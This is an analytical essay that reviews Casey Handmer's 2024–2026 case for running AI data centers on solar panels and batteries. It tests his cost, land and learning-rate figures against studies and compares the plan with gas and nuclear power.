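# Casey Handmer's case for powering AI data centers with solar panels and batteries

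## March 2024: the first proposal for a data center off the grid

Casey Handmer, a physicist who runs the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, argues that large AI data centers should make their own electricity using solar panels and batteries, with little or no connection to the public grid. He first proposed this in a March 2024 blog post, "How to Feed the AIs", and returned to it in November 2024, August 2025 and January 2026. His figures changed over that time.

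Handmer took a doctorate at Caltech and worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory before he founded Terraform in 2021. The company, which had twenty employees in November 2025 according to Core Memory's *The Magical Methane Machine*, uses solar power to make methane and methanol from air and water. Handmer writes in Terraform Industries' *Terraform 2026 Update* (2026) that he founded it on the bet that falling panel prices would make these fuels profitable. By his theory of prices, panels would become even cheaper if data center builders rushed into solar. In the short run, those builders also compete with Terraform for equipment, and they have more money. Weickert (2026), in *How Terraform built the cheapest solar in North America*, describes intense competition from them for the electrical gear that the company's test site needed.

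### Power as a limit on AI computing

A data center that draws 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major makers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW. In its *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months from August 2024. Builders take between 1 and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to 1 GW, counting projected dates. If the power line takes longer than that, the chips in the finished buildings sit idle.

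Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but cannot get it to them. Part of the delay comes from planners sizing grid upgrades as though every customer will draw full power at once. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* gives this as the reason so many developers are looking at isolated sites with their own generators and batteries. Someone who accepts Handmer's diagnosis of the grid could still prefer another remedy the CSIS paper describes, which is to stay connected and reward large customers for cutting their demand when power is scarce.

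Suppose a data center has a constant load, or power draw, of 1 MW, which comes to 24 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. Solar panels with a nameplate capacity of 1 MW produce that much power only under ideal conditions, and their average output is much lower because of nights, clouds and low sun. The capacity factor is average output over a year divided by nameplate capacity. Handmer put it at about 25% for Texas in *China is killing the US on energy*, an August 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. At that rate, 1 MW of panels yields an average of 6 MWh a day, so it takes 4 MW of panels to match the 1 MW load on average. Those panels can produce several times the load at midday but nothing at night, so batteries have to store the surplus for use after dark.

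Utilization is the share of its full yearly computing output that the data center achieves with the power it gets. With panels and no batteries, it would sit idle every night, and its utilization might be a third. Capital cost is the money spent to build something, and the cost per watt depends on which watts are counted. Panels at $1 per watt of nameplate capacity cost $4 per watt of load, because each watt of load needs four watts of panels.

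### The argument of "How to Feed the AIs"

The post appeared on March 12, 2024, and New Savanna's blog entry *How to power the AIs. It's a crazy new world* (2024) quoted it at length three days later. Handmer writes that American utilities were forecasting large growth in demand for the first time in decades, nearly all of it from data centers. Local lines lack the capacity for such concentrated loads, just as they lack it for the concentrated output of new wind and solar farms. Better sensors let a utility get somewhat more out of existing lines, but new lines need permits, compulsory purchase of land and slow, expensive construction. Even without these problems, he adds, data centers need power sooner than anyone could build conventional plants and lines. He therefore proposes to drop the assumption that a data center must have a grid connection, and to generate "most of the power" on site.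 "Most" stops short of full independence, though the costs he then gives are for running around the clock.

Fuel sells for too little to justify batteries, so a plant that makes it from sunlight has to run only by day. But a data center costs about $50 per watt by Handmer's estimate, or $50 million for a 1 MW load, and every idle hour wastes some of that. If the chips run a third of the time, the owner has spent $150 million per megawatt of average use. Spending another $4 million on panels and batteries lowers that to about $54 million, if it keeps the chips running nearly all the time.

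Handmer's rule is to keep adding panels and batteries until profit declines. If the computing is valued at what the data center cost, each additional percentage point of utilization is worth about 50 cents per watt. A reader suggested under the post that companies could avoid buying most of the batteries by training their models only while the sun shines. That would save at most a few dollars per watt, and it would leave a data center that cost $50 per watt idle for more than half the year.

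Handmer put the price of a continuous power supply at less than $4 per watt of load at 2024 prices, under a tenth of the cost of the data center. Bad weather requires overbuild, meaning more solar capacity than would meet the load on an average day. He expected that by 2028 about $4 per watt would buy a doubly redundant supply, and that utilization above 99.9% was achievable at an affordable price.

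The $4 figure isn't tied to a location, though location matters a great deal. Another reader pointed out that even Yuma, Arizona, one of the sunniest cities in the country, gets 3.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of sunlight per square meter a day in winter, compared with 8.6 in summer, and that New York gets 1.8 in December. Panels that produce enough electricity for the load on average over the year fall well short in the darkest weeks. Handmer later addressed this with a year-long simulation.

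A price of $4 per watt of load looks optimistic for an American site in 2024, based on a rough check against Terraform Industries' own desert array, which went live in July 2026. Terraform built the array for $0.70 per watt of nameplate capacity and calls it the cheapest solar ever deployed in North America. At a 25% capacity factor, that is $2.80 per watt of load, which leaves $1.20 for batteries. Running a 1 kilowatt load through 16 hours without useful sun takes 16 kWh of storage, so the batteries would have to cost no more than $75 per kWh, with nothing left for overbuild.

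Scaled up to 1 GW, the plan takes 20,000 acres, or about 31 square miles. Solar panels cover nearly all of it, and the batteries and data center occupy only a few acres. In August 2025 Handmer halved his land estimate to 10 acres per megawatt. The whole development costs around $60 billion, including $50 billion for the data center ($50 per watt) and $4 billion for the power supply ($4 per watt). The post does not itemize the rest. Handmer estimated that the site could hold roughly a million H100s, the Nvidia processors that AI companies were then buying in bulk. That is probably too many. An H100 draws 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling, which gives about 570,000 chips. The error does not affect the land and panel estimates, because they depend on the site's total load.

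Handmer also held that the array, the batteries, the buildings and the servers all have about the same lead time and are equally difficult to permit. His company's experience supports this for panels but not for batteries. Terraform bought its land in January 2026 and had a 1.8 MW array ready to run by early July. But Weickert, who led the project, calls the battery permit its most difficult failure. One piece of equipment needed a much larger class of battery than planned, which triggered a rigorous review by a fire department that had a bad history with large battery projects. A 1 GW data center would need over two thousand times as many panels, and batteries to match.

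### Power as a share of the total cost

Handmer's claim that power is a small part of the cost is more accurate than his estimate of $50 per watt, which is somewhat high. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that a typical AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of the facility's total power, which includes cooling and other overhead. The second figure, equal to $30 per watt, is the relevant one because a solar plant has to power the whole facility. At $4 per watt, power is 13% of that, somewhat more than Handmer's figure of a tenth.

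The result is similar for yearly costs. Epoch AI has modeled a data center on the grid with 1 GW of computing equipment and estimates its total cost at $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kWh, that servers draw 71% of their capacity on average, and that cooling and other overhead add 14% to the servers' draw. The electricity bill is then about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total.

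A solar and battery plant for the same site would have to supply up to 1.14 GW, which would cost about $4.6 billion at Handmer's price of $4 per watt. Epoch AI spreads the cost of buildings over their life at 13% a year, including interest. At that rate, the power plant would cost $590 million a year before maintenance, almost exactly the same as the grid bill. If the plant cost twice Handmer's price, the data center's total costs would rise by about 7%.

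Delay costs far more than that. Once the building and chips are ready, each month without power wastes about $660 million in other costs, more than the price of a year's electricity. This is the strongest point in the March 2024 post, and it does not depend on solar being cheap. It favors whichever power source can be running first. For most developers at the time, that was gas, until turbines ran short.

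### Learning rates

Handmer bases his confidence about later years on learning rates. A learning rate is the percentage by which a product's cost falls each time total production doubles. At a learning rate of *r*, *n* doublings multiply the cost by (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Handmer used 44% for solar and 23% for batteries, and said both were getting cheaper by a mid- to high-teens percentage each year. In the August 2025 interview he gave 43% for solar.

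His battery figure is close to other estimates, such as Our World in Data's long-run rate of 18.9% for lithium-ion cells. His solar figure is about twice the usual one. Our World in Data gives 20.2% for solar modules (finished panels), and pv magazine's *ITRPV says solar module prices fell 50% in 2023* (2024) reports a rate of 24.9% for 1976 to 2023 from the ITRPV, the industry's annual roadmap.

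Most of the gap comes from the starting year. ITRPV (2026) fits the same price record twice and gets 26.0% for 1976 to 2025 but 40.8% for 2006 to 2025. TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* attributes the higher figure to the rapid growth of manufacturing and to better technology. The choice of endpoints also raises it, because a shortage of refined silicon held prices above their long-run trend in the mid-2000s and a glut had pushed them down sharply by 2024.

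| Product and source | Period | Learning rate | Cost after three doublings, as a share of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, Handmer | March 2024 post | 44% | 18% |
| Solar, ITRPV | 2006–2025 | 40.8% | 21% |
| Solar, ITRPV | 1976–2025 | 26.0% | 41% |
| Solar, Our World in Data | long run | 20.2% | 51% |
| Batteries, Handmer | March 2024 post | 23% | 46% |
| Batteries, Our World in Data | long run | 18.9% | 53% |

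The price of solar modules in 2025 did not follow either learning rate. Manufacturers shipped 706 GW of modules, which raised the cumulative total by 29%. For that much growth, a learning rate of 44% implies a price drop of about 19%, and a rate of 26% implies about 10%. Instead, the price rose by 9%, to $0.09 per watt, after the Chinese authorities stepped in to regulate the market. One year proves little about a five-decade trend, but it shows that these curves track prices, which can differ from costs for years at a time.

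Stanford SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies* describes research on battery suppliers between 2013 and 2020 that separated the effect of a firm's own experience from other causes of falling costs. Costs fell by 9.2% each time a supplier doubled its cumulative output. That learning explained 42% of the total drop, and industry-wide advances in technology explained another 34%. The 9.2% isn't directly comparable to Handmer's 23%, which is based on doublings of the whole industry's output. Still, the result suggests that a surge in orders from data centers would not by itself bring prices down at Handmer's rate.

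More importantly for Handmer's case, the 44% learning rate for solar applies only to modules. At the world price of 9 cents per watt, modules account for only about an eighth of the $0.70 per watt that Terraform paid for its finished array. The rest goes to costs such as labor, permits, land and wiring, to which that rate doesn't apply. This weakens Handmer's forecast for 2028 and beyond, but it doesn't affect his 2024 price of $4, which he calculated from costs at the time.

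### The price of land

Handmer argues that a data center developer could afford 20,000 acres. A $60 billion development on that much land is worth $3 million an acre. At $100,000 an acre, the land would cost $2 billion, about 3% of the budget. That price is higher than almost any land outside the major cities can fetch, including prime farmland, so developers could outbid farmers nearly everywhere.

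The division makes the plan look slightly better than it is, because most of the $60 billion goes into a building that covers a few acres. For the power supply alone, $2 billion for land is $2 per watt, half the $4 that the panels and batteries cost. But no developer needs to pay that much. Handmer guessed in August 2025 that 50,000 acres in Texas would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, or thousands of dollars an acre. Finding that much land in one piece and getting permits for it is a bigger difficulty than the price. When Patel raised the problem, Handmer agreed that it was "kind of a nightmare".

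He also considered putting the computers in orbit but rejected the idea because he roughly guessed that the satellites would cost $10 per watt and the launches another $30. He speculated in the post that demand for AI could make it profitable to cover the entire Earth, including the oceans, with solar panels in about twenty years, though he found it hard to imagine chipmakers making even the first 100 billion processors.

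## November 2024 to August 2025: how many panels, how many batteries, how much land

In a November 2024 blog post, Handmer supported his case with a simulation. He used a year of Wyoming solar data in five-minute steps and tested arrays and batteries of many sizes on loads that cost different amounts to build. He priced panels at $200 per kilowatt (kW) of nameplate capacity and storage at $200 per kWh.

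A simulation like this goes through the year in order. At each step the array feeds the load, any surplus charges the battery, and the battery covers any shortfall until it is empty. Running through the whole year gives the utilization, *u*. If the load costs *L* dollars per kW and has *s* kW of panels and *b* kWh of storage for each kW, the best design is the one with the lowest cost per unit of work:

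(*L* + 200*s* + 200*b*) / *u*

### When batteries are worth buying

Handmer found that batteries are worth buying only for loads that cost more than about $1,000 per kW. A rough calculation gives the same threshold. Suppose 3 kW of panels cost $600 and can run a 1 kW load for eight hours a day. Adding 1 kWh of storage for $200 runs the load for a ninth hour. The storage lowers the cost per hour of running the load only if the load and panels together cost more than $1,600, so the load alone must cost more than $1,000. A data center costs $50,000 per kW, far above the threshold.

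As the load gets more expensive, the best amount of storage rises and then levels off near 15 hours, about the length of a midwinter night in Wyoming. The first 15 hours of storage get some use almost every night in winter, but any more would sit full for most of the year and be needed only during long runs of cloudy weather. Beyond 15 hours, Handmer found it cheaper to add panels, up to a capacity of 17 times the load.

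Panels are better than batteries for long dark spells because panels add energy every day, whereas a drained battery needs sun to recharge. Suppose a 1 kW load has 10 kW of panels and a full 15 kWh battery, and the panels average only 5% of their nameplate capacity for five days. They produce 12 kWh a day and the load needs 24 kWh, so the shortfall over the five days is 60 kWh. The battery covers 15 kWh of that. At Handmer's prices, covering the other 45 kWh with more storage would cost $9,000, while doubling the array would cost $2,000. An array rated at 17 times the load can power it through any day when the panels average 6% of nameplate capacity, about a quarter of their normal output in Texas.

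This result depends on very cheap panels. At the $0.70 per watt that Terraform paid for its finished array in 2026, doubling the array in the example would cost $7,000, and adding storage would be the better choice if batteries cost less than about $155 per kWh. In *The Marginal Energy Source's Past* (August 2025), Vernon expected installed batteries to fall well below $100 per kWh everywhere, as they already had in China. Handmer's assumptions were optimistic about panel prices and, if Vernon is right, cautious about battery prices. With more realistic prices for both, the best design would probably have fewer panels and more storage.

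For a load costing $50,000 per kW, the best utilization was about 98%, which leaves the equivalent of 175 hours a year without power. Higher utilization is possible but not worth the money. With 17 kW of panels and 15 kWh of storage per kW of load, the power supply costs $6,400 and the whole project $56,400. Another percentage point of utilization is then worth about $575. That would pay for nearly 3 kW more panels, but at 98% they would raise utilization by less than a point. The power supply also costs more than the $4 per watt ($4,000 per kW) Handmer gave in March 2024, when he expected utilization above 99.9% to be affordable. Wyoming's winters may explain some of the difference.

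### Solar power with 10% gas

A month later, five researchers from Scale Microgrids, Paces and Stripe published *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, a study of off-grid data centers that run on solar panels and batteries with gas generators as backup. Scale Microgrids builds small private power systems, Paces makes software for choosing energy sites, and Stripe is a payments company with a climate program. The researchers modeled thousands of combinations of panels, batteries and generators.

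Their cost calculator, as Ecosyste.ms' *offgridai* describes it, downloads weather data for a location, simulates the array's output, and works out how power flows between the array, battery, generator and data center. It then calculates yearly cash flows and a levelized cost, which is the lifetime cost of the system divided by the electricity it delivers. Running many cases gives the cheapest design for each share of solar power.

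The researchers summarized the results in *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* (North American Clean Energy, 2025). A system that gets 44% of its energy from solar costs nearly the same as one that runs only on gas. At 90% solar, electricity costs $23 per MWh more than gas alone. That premium is small compared with the cost of the computers. The 1 GW data center that Epoch AI modeled uses about 7 million MWh a year, so the premium would add $163 million, or 2%, to its total yearly costs.

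The researchers' summary puts the time from concept to operation at 12 to 18 months, if approvals are streamlined and parts of the work are done in parallel. The original study gave a longer estimate of around two years, with one to two years for land and permits and another one to two for building. Those ranges add up to two to four years, so two years is the fast end.

The last few percent of utilization are so expensive in Handmer's simulation because they require power through dark weeks. A gas generator can supply that power, and its owner pays for fuel only when it runs. But a gas plant that supplies 10% of the energy must be much larger than 10% of a full-size plant, because on the worst days it may have to carry the whole load. An example supplied with the calculator has 125 MW of generators for a 100 MW data center. A design without gas avoids this second power plant and its fuel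 supply.

Handmer, who described himself to Patel as a minority voice on the paper, thought the gas could be eliminated. He replied that panels cost 9 cents per watt and mounting 8 cents, a total of 17 cents, compared with roughly 85 cents in the study. An array ten times the size of the load would cost $1.70 per watt of load at his price and $8.50 at the study's. He therefore disagrees with the study mainly about the price of a finished solar farm, and the experience of his own company, Terraform, supports the study. Terraform's $0.70 per watt is about four times his figure and only 18% below the study's.

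Austin Vernon, who runs the heat-storage company Standard Thermal, has argued for keeping some backup generators. As Patel described Vernon's argument to Handmer in August 2025, generators that supply 10% of the electricity in winter cut the number of panels needed by 60%. Handmer accepted that there was a balance to strike and said that finding the best mix of panels, batteries, and diesel or gas was a simple optimization problem.

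If a site without backup needs 10 MW of panels for each megawatt of load, Vernon's reduction saves 6 MW. That saves about $1 million at Handmer's 17 cents per watt, and a generator and its fuel could easily cost that much. It saves $4.2 million at Terraform's price and $5.1 million at the study's. Backup also saves on batteries. So a developer who can get generators and fuel has good reason to keep them unless solar farms become several times cheaper than Terraform's.

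Vernon's essay points to another way to need fewer panels, with customers cutting their demand on the cloudiest days. This requires no generator or fuel, and data centers can do it by running their chips more slowly.

### The August 2025 recipe

In the interview with Patel, Handmer gave a recipe for a single 1 MW rack of computers in Texas. It was meant to have power 99.99% of the time, or "four nines". He started with 24 hours of storage, which takes six Tesla Megapacks, large batteries that hold about 4 MWh each and arrive one to a truck. For the panels he calculated:

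- 1 MW ÷ 25% capacity factor = 4 MW to meet the load on average
- 4 MW × 2.5 for overbuild = 10 MW
- 10 MW at one acre per megawatt = 10 acres

A 5 GW data center would need 5,000 times as much, or 50 GW of panels, 120 GWh of batteries and 50,000 acres. Handmer thought building at this scale might cut the quantities by 10–20%. The 50 GW of panels would be about 7% of all modules shipped worldwide in 2025.

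At the prices Handmer used in November 2024, the recipe costs $2 million for panels and $4.8 million for batteries, or $6.80 per watt of load. That is close to the cost of the Wyoming system, but the promised reliability is much higher. Four nines (99.99%) allows 53 minutes without power a year, compared with 175 hours at 98%. Texas has milder winters, and he said the south of the state would need less equipment. Still, these were round numbers he worked out in conversation.

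If the panels average 5% of their nameplate capacity, they produce 12 MWh a day, half of what the load needs, so two such days in a row would use up the 24 MWh battery. For a third day, Handmer proposed reducing the power to the chips, which he said would reduce computing only slightly. The recipe therefore reaches 99.99% availability only if a data center running at reduced power counts as available.

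He described to Patel a method of simulating one year and adding equipment until the system reached the desired number of nines. One year is too short to establish four nines (99.99% uptime). A single 12-hour outage uses up almost 14 years of allowed downtime, so the result depends on storms that may come once in a decade. An unusual storm matters much less for a 98% target.

On an average day the same array produces 60 MWh, and the data center uses 24 MWh. Handmer suggested that a nearby town could run on the surplus at almost no extra cost, since the array produces a surplus about 360 days a year. The town would need batteries or another source of power for the remaining days. Selling the surplus also requires a power line to the local utility, which a developer could add after the data center is running.

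### The land needed for each megawatt

Handmer's figure of one acre per megawatt of panels is too low. An acre is 4,047 square meters, and full sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter. At the 25% efficiency Handmer used, panels covering an entire acre would produce 1.01 MW. Vernon puts the efficiency of mass-market panels at about 21%, which lowers the maximum to 0.85 MW. Solar farms also leave space between the rows so the panels don't shade each other, and they need room for roads and equipment.

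Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, describes a 500 MW data center based on the December 2024 study. Its solar farms cover 19.7 square miles, slightly less than the island of Manhattan, and hold roughly 5 million panels. That is 25 acres per megawatt of load, even with gas supplying a tenth of the energy. If each panel is rated at 500 watts, the site has 2.5 GW of panels and uses about 5 acres per megawatt of panels. It then has 5 MW of panels for each megawatt of load, half as much as in Handmer's recipe, so the saving from backup is similar to Vernon's 60%.

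The 88-acre solar farm that xAI was building beside its Memphis data center in early 2026 is smaller and somewhat denser. xAI expected about 30 MW from it, or roughly 3 acres per megawatt if that is the nameplate capacity. At 3 to 5 acres per megawatt, Handmer's 10 MW array would take up 30 to 50 acres. The 10 acres he allowed would hold only 2 to 3.3 MW of panels, too few to run the load even on an average day.

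| Estimate | Acres per MW of load | Acres for 5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Handmer, March 2024 | 20 | 100,000 |
| December 2024 study, 90% solar with gas, from Reinhardt | 25 | 126,000 |
| Handmer, August 2025 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Handmer's August 2025 array at 3–5 acres per MW of panels | 30–50 | 150,000–250,000 |
| Handmer, January 2026 | 15 | 75,000 |

A different layout could close much of the gap. Many solar farms mount their panels on trackers, which turn to follow the sun and need wide spacing. Vernon argues that as panels get cheaper, it makes sense to lay them flat on simple racks, where they don't shade each other and can be packed two to three times as densely. Starting from 5 acres per megawatt, this would cut Handmer's array to 17 to 25 acres per megawatt of load, close to his March 2024 figure but still well above 10.

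Each flat panel also produces less electricity. At noon in midwinter in southern Texas, the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon, and a flat panel catches about 60% of the direct sunlight that one facing the sun would. On heavily overcast days the loss is small, because the light comes from the whole sky. Those days are the main reason for the overbuild, so flat panels may suit an off-grid data center better than their yearly output suggests.

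The error in Handmer's estimate has little effect on cost, since he put land at about 0.1% of the price of the chips. It matters more for where a developer can build. A site of 250,000 acres is about 390 square miles, and the developer has to assemble it from whatever land neighboring owners will sell. Handmer told Patel that the land doesn't have to be in one piece, since a developer can wire separate fields together, and that it doesn't have to be flat.

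In Reinhardt's example, the batteries take up 0.12 square miles and the gas plant takes up 0.04. Together they cover less than 1% of the site's total area, which is consistent with Handmer's claim that panels cover nearly all of such a site.

### The supply of suitable land

In January 2026 Handmer claimed that 150 million acres of desert in the western United States would support 10 terawatts (10,000 GW), about twenty times the country's average electricity use. That is 15 acres per megawatt, up from the 10 he had allowed in August 2025. But his August 2025 array would actually need 30 to 50 acres per megawatt, and at that density the same desert would support 3 to 5 terawatts.

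The December 2024 study found specific parcels in the Southwest with room for more than 1,200 GW of data centers. At 25 acres per megawatt, that is about 30 million acres, slightly more than the area of Pennsylvania and a fifth of the desert in Handmer's claim. The study projected that AI would need between 30 and 300 GW by 2030. Supplying 300 GW would take a quarter of the land identified, or about half if every site ran without gas, at 50 acres per megawatt.

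Ownership rules out much of the remaining land for developers who want to build quickly. Handmer cited Nevada as an example of abundant empty land, but by his figure the federal government owns about 90% of the state, so a developer would need federal permission to build on most of it. The researchers favored West Texas because 95% of the land there is private. Alcolea, in *U.S. Deserts Have 1,200 GW of Solar Power*, reports that most of the suitable parcels in the study are privately owned and that developers could buy them.

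Neighbors may object even when an owner is willing to sell. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) lists local backlash among the problems facing large off-grid projects. Building on the remote Texas land Handmer had in mind, where he said no one lives or ever will, would avoid some of that opposition.

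## August 2025: the comparison with gas and nuclear power, and a forecast for 2027

In the August 2025 interview, Patel asked why AI companies were choosing gas for their new data centers if solar was better. Handmer replied that they care whether power is available and hardly care what it costs. He estimated that serving a million tokens (the fragments of words that AI models read and write) costs a company about a dollar, including 10 cents for electricity. If electricity became 100 times as expensive, the company could cover the increase by raising a $100 subscription to $110.

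The example assumes that a subscriber uses only a million tokens, and heavy users use far more. But the argument holds at realistic prices. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that an off-grid power plant for 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, which an AI company can cover with about 20 days of revenue. According to COMPASS's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers*, a white paper from a University of Texas consortium, access to reliable power now drives most decisions about where to build.

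A company in this position will pay extra for the power source it can switch on first. When xAI built its first Memphis data center, it bought an existing building, rented gas turbines that arrived on trucks and tapped a local gas line. Handmer thought this was sensible because a gas pipeline carries far more energy than a power line and is easier to upgrade. His case for solar depends on what happens when many companies try to do the same.

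### The supply of gas turbines

Patel objected that the people choosing gas had money at stake. They were planning sites for 2028 or 2030 and could see how fast solar was getting cheaper. Handmer granted that they probably knew more about it than he did, but said they were choosing gas because turbines hadn't run out yet. Turbine makers could support 1 GW of new data centers a year indefinitely, but not 50 or 100 GW. He said they had already sold everything they could deliver before about 2030.

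The wait for gas turbines has since grown longer. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the backlog at GE Vernova, a large turbine maker, rose from 100 GW to 116 GW in the second quarter of 2026, when the company was taking reservations for 2031. By October the backlog was 122 GW and the company had sold slots for 2032, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026). GE Vernova expected its 2026 orders to cost about 50% more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. It shipped 5 GW in the third quarter and signed another 11 GW of orders and reservations. At that rate of shipment, the backlog would take six years to clear.

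Patel doubted that turbine output would stay limited, because makers of AI memory chips had also refused to expand, fearing that demand wouldn't last, and then expanded anyway. Handmer agreed that such a refusal usually means "write me a check". But he thought turbines were a harder case, because a factory expansion brings no benefit for three to five years, and the factory then has to stay busy for 20 years to earn back its cost. A bank can't be confident that turbines will still compete with solar panels and batteries by then.

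Solar manufacturers could supply far more data centers than GE Vernova could. Under Handmer's recipe of 10 GW of panels per gigawatt of load, the 706 GW of modules shipped worldwide in 2025 could power about 70 GW of data centers. GE Vernova's turbines could power about 20 GW a year at its recent pace, if all of them went to data centers. Reinhardt, who led the development of two well-known supercomputers, compares panels and batteries to the mass-produced processors and memory chips that made large-scale computing possible.

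Handmer overstated how fast the solar industry is growing. He told Patel that production doubles every two to two and a half years. In a March 2025 interview, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Terraform Industries' Casey Handmer on why solar beats nuclear* (2025), he put production at over 1,000 GW a year. Shipments leveled off at 706 GW in 2025.

He also said that tariffs were not a serious obstacle and that solar would still be a bargain with a 200% tariff on Chinese panels. On panels that cost 9 cents per watt, such a tariff would add 18 cents per watt. With ten watts of panels per watt of load, that comes to $1.80 per watt of load, less than 4% of the $50 per watt he gave for a data center.

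The main weakness of his turbine argument is that a data center can make electricity from gas without a large turbine. Holbrook and colleagues counted 12 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data center generators in 2025 and 22 a year later. Many make piston engines of 0.5 to 20 MW. OpenAI's 1.4 GW site in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each. Other developers have bought fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it.

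AI companies can also outbid other buyers for the turbines that remain. According to Ehsan, about 80% of GE Vernova's gas customers are utilities and other traditional buyers, which are more sensitive to price. Handmer's claim that AI companies barely care about the cost of power therefore helps explain why they have stayed with gas longer than he expected.

### Land, labor and permits

Patel suggested that a company would rather buy 50 gas turbines than hire 30,000 people to install 50,000 acres of panels in a desert. Handmer answered that chips would still dominate the cost, and that not everyone could get the turbines. He didn't say where the workers would come from.

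Handmer said the government had set aside about 100,000 acres each for Oak Ridge and Hanford, two sites of the wartime atomic bomb project. Hanford was several times larger, and Oak Ridge was smaller, at about 59,000 acres. The comparison shows that a project of this size is physically possible, but the government could force owners to sell their land, while a data center developer has to persuade them.

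Most solar farms on private land do not need a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), although Handmer said that one in the middle of nowhere would probably trigger a four-year review. NEPA requires federal agencies to study the effects of their own major decisions, such as granting a permit, funding a project or leasing federal land. It applies to a solar farm on private land only if the developer needs something from a federal agency, such as a permit to fill wetlands. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for the longest reviews, though agencies can extend it.

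Handmer's own bad experiences were in Southern California, where he said he hired a biologist for $10,000 because of a tuft of grass on a 40-acre industrial plot. California has its own environmental law, which covers many private projects that need state or local approval. Texas has no equivalent, so building on private land there, as he recommends, avoids most of this problem.

On federal land, choosing gas does not avoid NEPA review. Heatmap News' *Another Solar Company Trying Gas-Powered Data Center on Federal Lands* (2026) describes a plan by a subsidiary of the solar developer Arevia for a data center in Idaho with a 450 MW gas plant. The project would occupy 3,226 acres of federal land and would have to go through NEPA review.

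Gas plants also need air permits, which solar panels and batteries don't need. A permit can take a year or more even in the fastest states, according to Holbrook and colleagues. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year faces a full review, with air-quality modeling and public comment. Permit delays have forced two large projects to switch to cleaner fuel cells. xAI put the turbines for its second Memphis data center across the state line in Mississippi, where they could run for up to 12 months without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that decision in federal court.

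### Nuclear power

Handmer said little to Patel about nuclear power. He grouped it with coal and gas as a way of turning heat into electricity using expensive parts that spin at high speed. He recalled that these parts cost about $35 per MWh, before fuel and cooling. He called all three Brayton cycles, but that term describes gas turbines, in which hot gas drives the blades. Coal plants and today's reactors use steam, in a Rankine cycle.

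Handmer used the right term in March 2025, when he made the argument more fully. TBPN Digest summarizes him as saying that a reactor is a steam engine, and that its turbines and steam equipment make it more expensive than coal even if uranium is easy to buy. Solar panels have no moving parts and need no special labor to install. Vernon adds that traditional nuclear plants barely break even on the grid, even after paying off their construction costs.

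By Handmer's own reasoning, this argument matters less for AI companies. For the 1 GW data center that Epoch AI modeled, an extra $35 per MWh would add $245 million, or 3%, to yearly costs. A company that needed power urgently would accept the extra cost if the reactor were ready in time.

New reactors take too long to build. Work on the two newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, began in 2009 and finished in 2024. They cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW of capacity, or about $16 per watt. Small reactors may be quicker to build, but none was powering an American data center when Handmer spoke. Google's 2024 agreement with the developer Kairos Power calls for a first reactor by 2030 and a total of 500 MW by 2035.

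Restarting a closed reactor is much cheaper. In 2024 the power company Constellation announced a $1.6 billion plan to restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island, with Microsoft buying the electricity. That comes to about $1.90 per watt, less than half of even Handmer's March 2024 price for solar and batteries. Constellation originally planned to reopen it in 2028. But few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. The three American restarts announced by the end of 2025 (Three Mile Island, Palisades and Duane Arnold) total only about 2.2 GW.

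Nuclear power clearly needs less land than solar. A reader of Handmer's March 2024 post noted that the Palo Verde plant in Arizona occupies 4,000 acres and produces about 4 GW, or about one acre per megawatt. The reader put its construction cost at $3.40 per watt in 2022 dollars. Another reader replied that this figure leaves out interest, which adds up over a decade of building, and that the data center would need another source of power until the plant was finished.

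| Power source | Time needed | Capital cost per watt | Acres per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, August 2025 recipe | 2 to 4 years, by the December 2024 study's range | $6.80 at Handmer's prices; $11.80 with Terraform's array cost | 30–50 |
| On-site gas | Up to 6 years for a new GE Vernova turbine; less for some smaller generators | About $5 | About 0.05, from Reinhardt's example |
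| Restart at Three Mile Island | 4 years, as planned in 2024 | $1.90 | Existing site |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | 15 years | $16 | About 1, using Palo Verde |

The solar costs are per watt of load, the reactor costs are per watt of nameplate capacity, and the gas figure is per watt of computing equipment and excludes fuel.

### Sites with a light grid connection

Handmer also described a way to use the grid without building more of it. Some places in the United States once had an aluminum smelter and still have the power lines that served it. Older power plants nearby may run at a capacity factor of 40–50% when they could run at about 80%. A data center can use that spare capacity for most of the year if its operator agrees to disconnect it from the grid and run it on its own batteries when demand peaks.

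Suppose a 100 MW data center has to stop drawing grid power for five hours. It needs 500 MWh of storage, or about 125 Megapacks. At $200 per kWh, the batteries cost $100 million, or $1 per watt of load. The site needs about a fifth of the storage in Handmer's off-grid design, and no solar panels. Recharging over the other 19 hours of the day takes another 26 MW, so the grid has to supply about 126 MW during that time.

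Handmer considered the existing power supply and the smaller amount of land the main advantages over a solar site. But he said only "a handful" of places in the country were suitable. The batteries also give little protection against a grid emergency that lasts for days.

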